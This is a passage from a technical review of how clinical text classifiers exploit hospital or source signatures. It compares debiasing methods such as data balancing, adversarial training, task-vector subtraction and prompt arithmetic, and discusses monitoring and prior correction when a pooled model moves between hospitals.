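| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| MMD | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| DANN | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| GDRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| CDANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Removing the correlation between source and outcome from the training data worked best. The two next-best methods also depend on some form of balancing. DFR trains a model normally and then retrains only its last layer on a balanced subset. LISA mixes pairs of texts that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels. Tan and colleagues cite work suggesting that LISA's gains may come from implicitly balancing the data rather than from the mixing.

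MMD, DANN, GDRO and IRM were all within 0.02 of the unadjusted model on the source tasks. Scores on a single task typically varied by 0.02 to 0.06 between runs, so those differences mean little. More surprisingly, discarding texts did well even though, by the stated proportions, it would have left only about 520 of roughly 1,300 SHAC training notes.

CDANN has the better theoretical target but did no better than DANN on the source tasks. This does not refute the theory, because the target helps only if training reaches it, and Tan and colleagues still saw gaps between the sources in the representations. They report that methods such as MMD cannot easily remove these gaps.

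They may also have put MMD at a disadvantage by picking each method's settings on validation texts with the same source rates as the training data, where a strong penalty can reduce accuracy. In five of the six tasks, they chose a penalty strength of about 0.1 for MMD, the lowest value the search allowed. A stronger penalty might have done better after the reversal. A developer could check this by choosing the strength on validation sets with altered rates, as Landeiro and Culotta did for backdoor adjustment.

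The unadjusted model's accuracy under reversed rates rose slowly or even fell as training continued. Stopping early did not close the gap, even when Tan and colleagues used the test results to choose when to stop.

Tan and colleagues left backdoor adjustment out of the main comparison because it was not designed for fine-tuned networks. With default settings, it scored 0.52 on SHAC, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted model. It did better than the unadjusted model when the task was to predict death and the attribute was sex (0.39 against 0.28). The good results with logistic regression therefore don't necessarily carry over to a fine-tuned model. They still suggest exploring backdoor adjustment when a stress test shows that a model is sensitive to the source.

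Nearly all the damage to the toolkit's AUPRC scores came from ranking one source's texts against the other's. On the source tasks, the unadjusted model scored 0.69 on the pooled texts after the reversal, and the model trained after discarding texts scored 0.76. When Tan and colleagues calculated AUPRC within each source and averaged the results, the two models scored 0.74 and 0.73, respectively. On the attribute tasks, discarding texts raised the pooled score from 0.51 to 0.71, but both models scored 0.69 within groups. A hospital that only ranks its own patients might therefore gain little from these methods, but one that flags every note above a fixed probability could still benefit.

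These experiments covered only one direction of shift and one older language model, so they can't rule out that the penalties work better elsewhere.

### Removing hospital identity from other medical data

Researchers have also used adversaries to counter hospital differences in data other than text. Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, predicted COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs recorded at 187,881 emergency attendances across four NHS hospital trusts in England. About 2% of the Oxford patients were infected, compared with 12% of those from Bedfordshire, largely because the team had added nearly 115,000 Oxford patients from before the pandemic. A model could therefore have used signs of the hospital to predict infection.

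Their adversary saw only the model's prediction and the patient's true infection status, and tried to name the hospital. This aims directly at predictions that are independent of the source within each outcome, without requiring anything of the internal representation. The predictor's loss was

loss = L_outcome + L_outcome / L_source − λ × L_source

The middle term is large when the adversary is accurate and shrinks as the adversary's error grows. The team added it to guide the early stages of training.

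The adversary barely reduced the area under the ROC curve (AUC), from 0.905 to 0.902, but it also did little to even out performance across the four trusts. The standard deviation of the detection rate across trusts fell from 0.020 to 0.017, and that of the false-alarm rate from 0.053 to 0.048. The test set had only about 29 infected patients from Bedfordshire, so a single patient could change that trust's detection rate by more than three percentage points, and the smaller spread in detection rates could easily be chance. The test patients were also a random fifth of the same pool, with the same infection rates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would withstand a provenance shift.

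A follow-up, *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning* (Yang, Soltan and colleagues, 2023), found a clearer drawback. It compared several models, each set to detect about 90% of infections, on the same four trusts.

| Model | Spread in detection rate | Spread in false-alarm rate | Uninfected patients correctly cleared | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 0.022 | 0.065 | 67.6% | 0.891 |
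| Adversarial training | 0.022 | 0.045 | 64.2% | 0.882 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.010 | 0.040 | 62.2% | 0.879 |

The reinforcement-learning model received larger rewards for correct answers about patients from trusts with fewer records. Its results were the most even across trusts, but it would have wrongly flagged about 730 more of the 13,529 uninfected test patients than the ordinary network, and the adversarial model about 460 more. Some of the evenness therefore came with worse overall performance.

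Adversarial training removed far more of the hospital signal in Zhang (2025), *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*. Zhang left 11 existing image models unchanged and trained a small network, an adaptor, on top of each, with an adversary attached. The task was to distinguish two types of breast cancer in 4,029 slide patches from four hospitals.

For the UNI model, accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 78% to 22%, about chance level for four hospitals, while accuracy on cancer type stayed at 93%. For Phikon-v2, the model from which the hospital had been easiest to identify, hospital accuracy fell from 92% to 48% and cancer accuracy from 87% to 86%.

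The conditions were favourable, however. Zhang balanced the cancer types and hospitals when assembling the slides, which avoided most of the conflict between hiding the hospital and keeping the diagnosis. Zhang also kept only patches that another model had already classified correctly with high confidence, so the cancer types were unusually easy to tell apart. It is unclear whether the low hospital accuracy was measured with the adversary or with a new classifier trained afterwards, which might recover information the adversary missed. Zhang did not test the adaptors on slides from a fifth hospital or on data with altered cancer rates, so the experiment shows that an adaptor can hide much of the hospital signal but not that this makes diagnosis more reliable.

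## Removing source knowledge from a trained model by subtraction

The methods so far act before or during training, but a developer can also edit the weights of a model that has already learned to use the source. Ding trains a second copy of the model to recognise the source, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the first model.

Ding and colleagues published the approach in the *Journal of Biomedical Informatics* in August 2025, as *Tailoring task arithmetic to address bias in models trained on multi-institutional datasets*. The results here are from Ding's 2024 thesis.

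### Task vectors

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, θ:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

A task vector lists how much training changes each of a model's weights. If training raises a weight from 0.30 to 0.45, the entry for that weight is 0.15. Ilharco and colleagues introduced task vectors in 2022 and showed that adding the vectors for two tasks to the pretrained weights gives a model that can do both. They also showed that subtracting a vector makes the model worse at that task, which is useful for reducing unwanted behavior such as producing toxic text.

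Ding's first method, Task Arithmetic for Provenance Effect Reduction (TAPER), combines a vector to keep with a vector to remove:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained model to predict the outcome from the pooled notes. Its task vector, τ_outcome, includes the clinical evidence and anything the model learned about the source.
2. Fine-tune another copy of the same pretrained model, on the same notes, to predict the source. This gives τ_source.
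3. Subtract a multiple of the second vector from the first:

new weights = θ_pretrained + τ_outcome − λ × τ_source

The developer needs to know the source of every training note but not of new notes. Setting λ to 0 restores the unadjusted model, and the developer can change λ later without retraining.

Pote and Pradhan (2025), in *Unlearning Machine Learning Bias using Task Vector Arithmetic*, apply a similar subtraction to models of tabular data. They get the vector to subtract by fine-tuning on highly biased data.

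### Why the direction matters

Suppose a simple model starts with two weights at zero, one for the clinical phrase and one for a header that identifies hospital A. In the two-hospital example, the phrase triples the odds of the outcome, and the odds are nine times as high at A as at B. Training on the outcome therefore gives weights of about 1.1 for the phrase and 2.2 for the header, the natural logarithms of 3 and 9. Suppose training a second copy to recognise A gives weights of 0 for the phrase and 4 for the header.

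With λ = 0.55, the subtraction reduces the header's weight from 2.2 to zero and doesn't change the phrase's weight. With λ = 1, it overcorrects, reducing the header's weight to −1.8, so the model treats notes from A as less likely to be positive.

If the second copy learns to recognise B instead, its weight for A's header is −4. Subtracting 0.55 times that weight raises the model's weight for the header from 2.2 to 4.4, so the model relies on the source twice as much.

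In TAPER, this direction depends on the developer's arbitrary choice of which source counts as the positive class. In Ding's experiments, it was always the second source. Dominance-Aligned Polarized Provenance Effect Reduction (DAPPER) differs only in training the source model to recognise the source with the higher positive rate. The two methods are therefore identical at a training ratio of 5 and use opposite directions at a ratio of 0.2.

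The table gives RoBERTa's robustness slopes at a training ratio of 0.2.

| Method | Cognitive distortion | Hate speech | SHAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | −0.211 | −0.191 | −0.049 |
| TAPER | −0.182 | −0.137 | −0.025 |
| DAPPER | −0.135 | −0.075 | −0.019 |

DAPPER reduced the slopes by 36% to 61%. But TAPER also reduced them, even though its source vector pointed in the wrong direction, so the two-weight example doesn't fully explain the reductions. Subtracting either vector may weaken features that both tasks depend on.

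Direction mattered much more for Llama-2. With λ = 1 and a training ratio of 0.2, TAPER lowered the worst-case AUPRC on cognitive distortion from 0.57 to 0.41, while DAPPER raised it to 0.63. On hate speech, TAPER lowered it from 0.76 to 0.46, and DAPPER lowered it to 0.73.

Real models also mix clinical and source information. The phrase appears in 160 of A's notes and 96 of B's, so a model trained to recognise A may also give the phrase weight, unless the header identifies the hospital perfectly. If that weight were 0.5, subtracting the vector with λ = 0.55 would lower the phrase's weight in the outcome model from 1.1 to about 0.8, removing useful clinical evidence along with the source signature.

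### Making it affordable with LoRA

A full task vector for the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 has seven billion entries, and the method requires two of them. Ding reduces the cost with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and learns each matrix of changes as the product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = B × A

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, ΔW has about 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so together they have 65,536 entries, 1/256 as many as ΔW.

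The product BA is the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, so it is already a task vector. The subtraction becomes

ΔW_new = B_outcome A_outcome − λ × B_source A_source

The developer has to multiply each pair before subtracting, because subtracting the thin matrices separately would give a different result.

Ding applied LoRA only to the query and value matrices, two of the sets of weights that control how the model relates words to each other. This left about 4 million trainable parameters. Ding stored the model's weights at 8-bit precision to save memory. RoBERTa is small enough that Ding fine-tuned all 125 million of its parameters, so the comparison between the two models also reflects this difference in training.

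### The choice of λ

Ding tried values of λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2. The "optimal" λ for each model and dataset was the one with the highest worst-case AUPRC on the test data. A developer could not choose λ this way in practice, because it would require labelled notes from after the shift. Ding therefore also estimated λ for each dataset by averaging the optimal values from the other two datasets.

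The table gives Llama-2's worst-case AUPRC with DAPPER.

| Dataset | Training ratio | Unadjusted | λ = 1 | "Optimal" λ | λ from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortion | 0.2 | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| Cognitive distortion | 5 | 0.544 | 0.788 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | 0.755 | 0.728 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| Hate speech | 5 | 0.683 | 0.813 | 0.874 | 0.856 |
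| SHAC | 0.2 | 0.959 | 0.568 | 0.967 | 0.966 |
| SHAC | 5 | 0.951 | 0.707 | 0.970 | 0.951 |

The estimated λ scored within 0.02 of the optimal λ in every setting. In one setting it scored slightly higher, which is possible because the estimate is an average and may fall between the values Ding tried. The large gains therefore don't depend on tuning λ to the same test set used to measure them. But the training sets for all three datasets had the same size and source rates, and a hospital's data might differ from these datasets more than they differ from each other.

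A bad choice of λ can do far more harm than the confounding does. On SHAC at a training ratio of 0.2, λ = 1 lowered the worst-case score from 0.959 to 0.568, while the best possible λ would have raised it by only 0.008. The unadjusted Llama-2 was already good at finding drug use in both hospitals' notes, so subtraction could improve the score only slightly.

As λ rises from zero, the slope usually gets flatter and the worst case improves. Beyond some point, one improves at the expense of the other, and eventually both collapse. Llama-2 usually did best with λ around 0.2 or 0.4, while RoBERTa did best with λ around 1. When the training ratio was 0.2, RoBERTa's best λ was 0.8 for SHAC, 1.0 for hate speech and 1.2 for cognitive distortion.

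Ding acknowledges that no theory specifies the length or direction of the resulting vector. The differences may arise because some source vectors are much longer than others relative to the outcome vector. *DisTaC* (2025) identifies unequal lengths as one of two factors that are especially harmful when developers merge models by combining task vectors, though it does not address removing a confounder.

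As a control, Ding applied DAPPER to models trained with equal positive rates in both sources, so there was no confounding to remove. Ding reports no significant effect in one part of the thesis, but harm to robustness and worst-case performance in another. Either way, a team should check that positive rates differ between its sources before using the method.

### Better when rates reverse, worse when they don't

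The gains in Llama-2's worst case came with large losses in its best case. This table compares the unadjusted model with DAPPER at the optimal λ.

| Dataset | Training ratio | Slope | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive distortion | 0.2 | −0.198 → 0.152 | 0.81 → 0.51 |
| Cognitive distortion | 5 | 0.214 → −0.269 | 0.85 → 0.47 |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | −0.095 → 0.121 | 0.89 → 0.69 |
| Hate speech | 5 | 0.171 → −0.175 | 0.92 → 0.62 |
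| SHAC | 0.2 | −0.017 → −0.007 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| SHAC | 5 | 0.021 → 0.002 | 0.98 → 0.97 |

The slope changed sign at both training ratios on cognitive distortion and hate speech. The average size of the slope across all six settings was therefore no better after adjustment (0.121) than before (0.119). The average worst case rose from 0.74 to 0.88, the highest of any method in the thesis, but the average best case fell from 0.91 to 0.71.

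Much of the most impressive single result, the rise from 0.544 to 0.861 on cognitive distortion, could come from the model reversing the association between source and outcome that it learned in training. The DANN results showed that a model that cannot otherwise predict the outcome can score about 0.80 on such a test this way. The best-case score of 0.47, slightly below that of a random ranking, fits this explanation.

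Choosing the λ with the highest worst-case score can favour this kind of overcorrection, and averaging the optimal values from other datasets has the same problem. A developer who wants a model that ignores the source would do better to choose the λ that brings the slope closest to zero, then check that accuracy is still acceptable.

The effects on RoBERTa were smaller but more balanced. On the cognitive distortion data, at a training ratio of 5, DAPPER reduced RoBERTa's slope from 0.156 to 0.025 and raised its worst case from 0.62 to 0.73. At a ratio of 0.2, the worst case rose only from 0.58 to 0.62. Going by the slope, the unadjusted model's best case at that ratio would have been about 0.87, compared with 0.81 after adjustment, so adjustment would lose slightly more if the rates stayed the same than it would gain if they reversed.

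DAPPER also brought RoBERTa's AUPRC on the two cognitive-distortion sources closer together when Ding scored them separately. However, logistic regression with backdoor adjustment usually had a flatter slope than either fine-tuned model with DAPPER. The strongest case for DAPPER is when a team needs a large language model's accuracy and has good reason to expect the source rates to reverse. (The adjusted RoBERTa in the earlier word-importance analysis was a DAPPER model with λ = 1.)

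### Masking weights instead of subtracting

The same research group has tried setting weights to zero to reduce confounding by the speaker's gender, rather than by the hospital or study a transcript came from. In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to stop a model from using differences in how men and women speak to predict dementia.

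The Extended Confounding Filter trains BERT to detect dementia and then continues training it to predict gender. It records how far each weight moves during the second stage and sets the weights that moved most to zero in the dementia model. An older version did this only in the final classification layer. The extended version also unfreezes the layers below, one at a time, because they may contain information about gender.

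The Dual Filter is closer to DAPPER. It trains two copies of BERT from the same starting point, one to predict dementia and one to predict gender, and lists the weights that changed most in each. Suppose weights 1, 2 and 3 changed most for dementia, and weights 3, 4 and 5 for gender. The developer can set to zero only the shared weight (3), only the weights specific to gender (4 and 5), or all three gender weights (3, 4 and 5).

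Masking doesn't require choosing a direction, because zeroing a weight has the same effect whichever gender is coded as positive. But it also erases what the weight contributed before fine-tuning, whereas subtraction changes only part of it. Zeroing a weight used for both gender and dementia could also remove evidence of dementia.

The researchers used transcripts of 290 people describing the Cookie Theft picture, from DementiaBank, and 394 interview transcripts from the Carolinas Conversation Collection. They varied how common dementia was among men and women, then reversed the ratio for testing. Both filters narrowed the gap between men and women in false positives and in the predicted chance of dementia, though overall detection of dementia was slightly worse.

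Sheng and colleagues also argue that gender confounds the task even in balanced data. BERT's AUPRC differed between men and women by 0.055 in DementiaBank and 0.152 in the Carolinas collection before balancing, and by 0.068 and 0.102 after. But a model trained on balanced data has no difference in dementia rates between men and women to learn, so these gaps need another explanation. One gender's transcripts may be harder to classify. The tests with reversed rates are better evidence about confounding.

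A developer can also remove source information from a model's embeddings without changing its weights. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues do this with linear concept erasure, which removes the directions in an embedding that reveal a known attribute such as the text's source. Measures of document similarity and clustering improved for every embedding and task they tested, and performance on unrelated benchmarks did not get worse. This is encouraging for teams that pool texts, but grouping similar documents is a different task from predicting an outcome whose rates have reversed.

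### Subtracting learned prompts

In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply task arithmetic to a much smaller set of numbers. These numbers make up a soft prompt, a series of trainable vectors placed before the embeddings of a note's words. Training changes only the prompt, not the language model. The paper's main experiments use GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and prompts of 100 vectors. Each vector has 768 numbers, so a prompt has 76,800.

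The software classifies a note by comparing the model's scores for two possible next words, one for each label. The model has no separate classifying layer, so a task vector is only the change in the prompt.

In the simplest version, prompt arithmetic, the team trains one prompt for the outcome and another for the source, both from the same starting point, then combines the changes as in TAPER. Because the prompts interact, subtracting the source change from the outcome prompt may not undo the effect that the source change had on its own.

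Subtracting the change that source training made to a prompt may not reverse that training's effect on the model's output. Suppose a model has a single prompt value, which starts at 1, and its output is the square of that value. Training for the outcome raises the value to 3, and training separately for the source raises it from 1 to 2. The source training increases the output by 3, from 1 to 4, but subtracting the same change of 1 from the outcome prompt lowers the output by 5, from 9 to 4.

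Linearisation avoids this interaction by replacing the model with a straight-line approximation around some prompt P:

f(P + τ) ≈ f(P) + ∇f(P) · τ

where ∇f(P) is how quickly the output changes as each number in the prompt changes. Under this approximation, the effects of two changes simply add up. The drawback is that linearised models learn the outcome less well.

Hybrid Prompt Arithmetic (HyPA) uses linearisation only for the source. The team first trains the outcome prompt normally. It then linearises the model around that finished prompt, trains a source change there, and combines the two:

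new prompt = outcome prompt + λ × source change

The starting point matters because the approximation is accurate only near it. In the example with the square, the slope is 2 at the original value of 1 and 6 at the trained value of 3. Moving from 3 to 2 lowers the output by 5, so the slope at 3 gives a much better estimate. The formula adds the source change, so λ may need to be positive or negative depending on which source the change points towards.

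### What the prompt experiments found

Sheng and colleagues tested the three versions on five datasets. The confounder was the source for SHAC and hate speech. For the other three, it was the patient's sex (predicting death from MIMIC-III notes), whether the comment mentioned Black people (toxic comments) and whether the product was clothing (Amazon reviews). In both training and testing, half of all texts were positive and half came from each group. Each cell gives the worst-case AUPRC, with the size of the slope in brackets.

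| Dataset | Training ratio | Prompt arithmetic | Fully linearised | HyPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.2 | 0.86 (0.063) | 0.61 (0.080) | 0.92 (0.022) |
| SHAC | 5 | 0.58 (0.195) | 0.67 (0.105) | 0.65 (0.174) |
| Death in hospital | 0.2 | 0.41 (0.225) | 0.51 (0.010) | 0.44 (0.169) |
| Death in hospital | 5 | 0.45 (0.124) | 0.52 (0.023) | 0.51 (0.051) |
| Hate speech | 0.2 | 0.45 (0.289) | 0.45 (0.201) | 0.66 (0.133) |
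| Hate speech | 5 | 0.50 (0.282) | 0.56 (0.082) | 0.53 (0.211) |
| Toxic comments | 0.2 | 0.53 (0.271) | 0.54 (0.029) | 0.79 (0.073) |
| Toxic comments | 5 | 0.71 (0.141) | 0.57 (0.072) | 0.75 (0.103) |
| Amazon reviews | 0.2 | 0.95 (0.020) | 0.85 (0.012) | 0.97 (0.011) |
| Amazon reviews | 5 | 0.96 (0.014) | 0.87 (0.011) | 0.98 (0.002) |

HyPA had a higher worst-case score and a flatter slope than ordinary prompt arithmetic in all ten settings. The fully linearised version often had the flattest slope, but partly because it had learned little. For example, it scored barely above 0.5, the score of a random ranking, when predicting deaths in hospital.

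The clinical results are mixed. HyPA worked well on SHAC at a training ratio of 0.2. At a ratio of 5, its worst-case score was 0.07 higher than that of ordinary prompt arithmetic, but the score had a standard deviation of 0.20 across five runs, so the lead is weak evidence that HyPA works better. No version produced a useful model for deaths in hospital when the rates were reversed.

The team also used a measure that counts both stability and accuracy, with lower values being better:

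adjusted integral = average of |best case − AUPRC at each test ratio| + (1 − best case)

This measure penalises a model for doing either better or worse when rates reverse, so it would reveal the overcorrection that Ding's worst-case scores reward. HyPA beat ordinary prompt arithmetic on it in nine of the ten settings. The exception was deaths in hospital at a ratio of 5.

Sheng and colleagues chose λ without using the shifted test data, whereas Ding used it. They picked the value with the highest AUPRC on the worse-scoring group in validation data that had the same rates as the training data. This is more realistic, but for SHAC that group is a single hospital. A source signature shared by nearly all of a hospital's notes hardly affects how they rank against each other, so the score is a weak guide to how much of the source's influence to remove. For SHAC at a ratio of 5, choosing λ on the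 test data instead improved HyPA's adjusted integral from 0.26 to 0.22, and HyPA was the best of the three versions either way.

To find out what the subtraction does inside the model, the team trained a probe to identify the source or group from the model's internal representation. They also measured how strongly the difference between the two groups' average representations pushed the model towards one label:

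sensitivity = |task direction · (average for group 1 − average for group 0)|

On SHAC and hate speech, the probe stayed accurate at every value of λ, but sensitivity fell at extreme values. The model could still distinguish the sources but relied less on the difference. On deaths in hospital, probe accuracy and sensitivity both fell, which suggests that HyPA removed some of the information itself. The team cautions that these measurements do not establish a single mechanism.

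HyPA also outperformed GDRO, IRM, DANN, DFR and one other established method on nearly all of the five datasets. It performed about as well as task arithmetic applied to all of GPT-2's weights, with far fewer trainable parameters. But the comparison did not include balancing the training data, which had worked best in Tan and colleagues' tests.

HyPA's advantage over ordinary prompt arithmetic disappeared in the largest model. On SHAC and hate speech, HyPA raised the average AUPRC across test ratios from 0.818 to 0.843 with the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a 2025 model, and from 0.807 to 0.845 with the 1.7-billion version. With 8 billion parameters, both methods scored about 0.91. The team used the same prompt length for every model and did not determine whether this choice, the architecture or the model's depth explains the difference.

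## Portability and patient safety when a pooled model moves to another hospital

The experiments on these remedies resample stored notes to simulate a change in source rates. Such a change may occur when a hospital uses a pooled model, but the model may also move to a hospital that supplied no training notes, or a training hospital may change its templates and lose its signature. Clinicians might not be able to tell apart the errors from these three situations, but each needs different checks and corrections.

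### Three situations and the errors they cause

In the two-hospital example, the training rates were 50% at hospital A and 10% at hospital B. With a cut-off of 50%, the source-using model flags a note only if it has both the clinical phrase and A's signature. The table shows that model's results on 400 notes in each situation.

| Situation | True positive rate | Notes resemble | Flagged | Flagged and positive | Positives missed |
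|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, as in training | 50% | A | 160 | 120 | 80 |
| B, as in training | 10% | B | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| B's rate rises | 50% | B | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| A's rate falls | 10% | A | 96 | 24 | 16 |
| New hospital C writes like A | 10% | A | 96 | 24 | 16 |
| New hospital D writes like B | 50% | B | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| A loses its signature | 50% | B | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Suppose B's rate rises because it opens a specialist clinic. The model still uses the old rate and misses all 200 positive notes there. Even a model with the right rate would miss 80 of them, because those notes lack the phrase, so the outdated rate accounts for the other 120.

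If A's rate falls instead, the main harm is false alarms, since 72 of the 96 flags are wrong. Which error is worse depends on the use. In the software that alerts doctors to patients who should get anti-clotting treatment, a missed note about active bleeding could lead a doctor to prescribe a drug that makes the bleeding worse.

The cut-off also matters. At 20%, the model would flag B's notes that contain the phrase and catch 120 of the 200 positives after the rise. But it would also flag every note from A, whatever was written about the patient.

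At a new hospital, the model applies the rate it learned from whichever training hospital has similar notes. Two hospitals with the same record system may share headers but treat very different patients, as A and C do in the table. If C's rate were also 50%, the predictions would be right only by coincidence. A hospital that resembles neither A nor B is also at risk. If the model relies only on the presence of A's header, it will treat any note without that header as one of B's.

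Hospital A can replace its record system without any change in its patients or its positive rate. If its notes lose the header, the model's estimate for a note with the phrase drops from 75% to 25%, and the number of flags falls from 160 to zero. This isn't a provenance shift, because the rate within A hasn't changed. The size of the error depends on how the model stores the signature. If it had learned a separate mark for each hospital, with equal and opposite weights, the estimate for A's notes with the phrase would fall to 50%, which is exactly the cut-off.

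### Why a random split looks reassuring

A random split keeps the training rates, so it favours the model that uses the source. In the example, that model has an AUPRC of 0.61, compared with 0.46 for the source-blind model. A developer who relied on this comparison would choose the model that later misses every positive note at B.

Testing on later patients can reverse a developer's conclusions. In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a BERT model on pooled admission notes from four hospitals in one New York health system to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. At the smallest hospital, the AUC was 70.9% on randomly chosen notes from the training period but 51.2% on later notes from new patients, which is hardly better than guessing. The team then trained a model for that hospital using similar notes from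 the other three. This raised the AUC on the random test to 74.8% but lowered it on the later patients to 50.0%.

Confounding by provenance probably does not explain the drop. The smallest hospital's readmission rate (14.4%) was close to the largest's (14.8%), and a signature shared by all of one hospital's notes would not change how the model ranks those notes against each other. Rahman and colleagues point to the number of training notes, the patients' age and other illnesses, and the length of the notes. Another possible explanation is that the random test included patients whose other notes were in the training set.

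### What each check can miss

Leaving one site out means training on every hospital but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for each hospital. It is the closest imitation of a move to a new hospital. With only two hospitals, however, each model trains on a single hospital and can't learn a difference in rates between them, so the test can't detect confounding that comes from pooling the two. With more hospitals, the test can miss this confounding if the hospital left out resembles a training hospital with a similar rate.

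A model can perform worse at another hospital without being confounded by provenance. *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?* (Chen, Conway and colleagues, 2026) studied a classifier that detects self-harm in the short notes that emergency staff write when a patient arrives. Its AUPRC was 0.85 at the Royal Melbourne Hospital, where it was trained, and 0.78 at Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a rural part of the same Australian state. Because its training notes came from only one hospital, the classifier could not have learned a difference in self-harm rates between hospitals.

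Differences in wording are a more likely cause of the drop in score. Chen and colleagues identified 472 single words important for recognising self-harm at Melbourne and 365 at Latrobe, but only 213 were on both lists. Latrobe's distinctive phrases included references to the police, while Melbourne's included relationship breakdown and other social stressors, possibly because only Melbourne had an emergency mental health team. The main themes, such as overdoses, were similar at both hospitals. The team did not test whether standardising the wording would restore the score.

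Pooling notes from these two hospitals might still be fairly safe. The positive rates were 1.4% at Melbourne and 1.7% at Latrobe, so a model could gain little by identifying which hospital a note came from, however much the wording differed between them.

Reporting scores separately for each hospital can show where the model performs badly, but AUPRC alone is not enough. Within hospital B, the source-using and source-blind models rank the notes identically, so they have the same AUPRC. At the 50% cut-off, however, the source-blind model detects 60% of B's positive notes and the source-using model detects none. A team should therefore also report each hospital's detection rate, false-alarm rate and calibration.

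Separate scores can also hide differences in labelling. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) used 180 admission notes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 200 discharge notes from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. A medical student labelled the NIH notes and a radiology resident labelled the Boston ones, and neither labelled any of the other's notes. Anaemia from blood loss was present in 0.6% of the NIH notes and 26.5% of the Boston notes. The patients and note types probably explain most of that gap, but nobody can rule out that the two readers also labelled differently. If a model learned the habits of each hospital's reader, it would look accurate when tested against labels from the same readers.

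Resampled stress tests cover a change in rates at a training hospital, but they only redraw existing notes, so they can't test the effect of changed templates. A developer could add a simple test by deleting or swapping headers in copies of the notes and counting how many predictions cross the cut-off, though this works only for signatures that someone has noticed. In the example, deleting A's header would remove all 160 flags.

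A classifier trained to predict which hospital a note came from can be useful after deployment because it needs no outcome labels, though it can't show whether the outcome model uses the note's source. A team could run it on a new hospital's notes to see which training hospital they resemble. At hospital A, a sudden fall in the share of notes classified as A's would be a sign that the templates had changed. But a classifier with only two possible answers will assign every note to A or B, even a note that resembles neither.

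Monitoring the local positive rate is the most direct way to detect a shift at a training hospital. The model's predictions are a poor substitute, because when hospital B's positive rate rises from 10% to 50%, the average predicted probability there rises only from 10% to 13%. Reviewing flagged notes doesn't help either, because the model flags none of B's. To measure the rate, staff have to label a random sample of all B's notes, flagged or not.

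A hundred labeled notes would easily distinguish a positive rate of 50% from one of 10%. But with an outcome as rare as self-harm in the Australian notes, a hundred would contain only one or two cases, and a hospital would need to label several hundred to detect a doubling of the rate. A template change doesn't alter the positive rate, so monitoring that rate would miss it. The warning sign of a template change is a sudden fall in the number of notes the model flags.

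Good reporting can help outsiders judge the risk. Authors who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist by Collins, Moons and colleagues for studies of clinical prediction models, report the number and location of the centres that supplied data. They also report the number of outcome events in each data source, where applicable, and any results on how performance varied between hospitals. Readers could use these figures to calculate each hospital's positive rate and see how much a model might gain from recognising the source. However, the checklist covers only reporting and doesn't require authors to run a stress test or check whether the model uses the source.

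### Keeping the source and correcting for the local rate

Instead of hiding the source, a team can let the model use it and then replace the hospital's old rate with the current one. This is called prior correction. It uses Kina and Petersen's formula, with the hospital's current rate in place of a common one:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (current odds at the hospital / training odds at the hospital)

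After B's rate rises to 50%, its odds are 1, compared with 1/9 in training, so the team multiplies the odds of every prediction there by 9. For a note with the phrase, the model predicts 25%, or odds of 1/3. The correction raises the odds to 3, or 75%, which is right. For a note without the phrase, it raises the estimate from 5% to 33%.

The table compares three models after both hospitals' rates have reversed, using the 50% cut-off and 400 notes from each hospital.

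| Model | Flagged | Flagged and positive | False alarms | Positives missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the source, old rates | 96 | 24 | 72 | 216 |
| Blind to the source | 256 | 144 | 112 | 96 |
| Uses the source, corrected rates | 160 | 120 | 40 | 120 |

The corrected model makes 160 errors, compared with 208 for the source-blind model and 288 for the uncorrected one. But it misses more positives than the source-blind model because it flags nothing at A, where even a note with the phrase now has only a 25% chance of being positive. A hospital that considers missed cases worse than false alarms should lower the cut-off.

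The formula assumes that the hospital's positive notes still read as they did before, and that its negative notes do too. It also assumes that the model was well calibrated at that hospital, with the training rate fully reflected in its predictions. The source-blind model started from the pooled rate of 30%, so applying the same factor of 9 would raise its prediction from 56% to 92% instead of the correct 75%.

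The team also needs to know the current rate. Labelling a random sample is the safest way to estimate it, but the label-shift method of Lipton and colleagues can work without new labels. That method gave a misleading answer for the pooled notes, because each hospital's share of the positives had changed. Within one hospital, the change really is a label shift if the text of positive and negative notes stays the same. With a cut-off of 20%, the model flags 60% of B's positive notes and 20% of its negative ones. If it now flags 40% of all B's notes, then

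current rate = (40% − 20%) / (60% − 20%) = 50%

The calculation is possible only if the cut-off is low enough for the model to flag some notes. At 50%, it flags none of B's notes.

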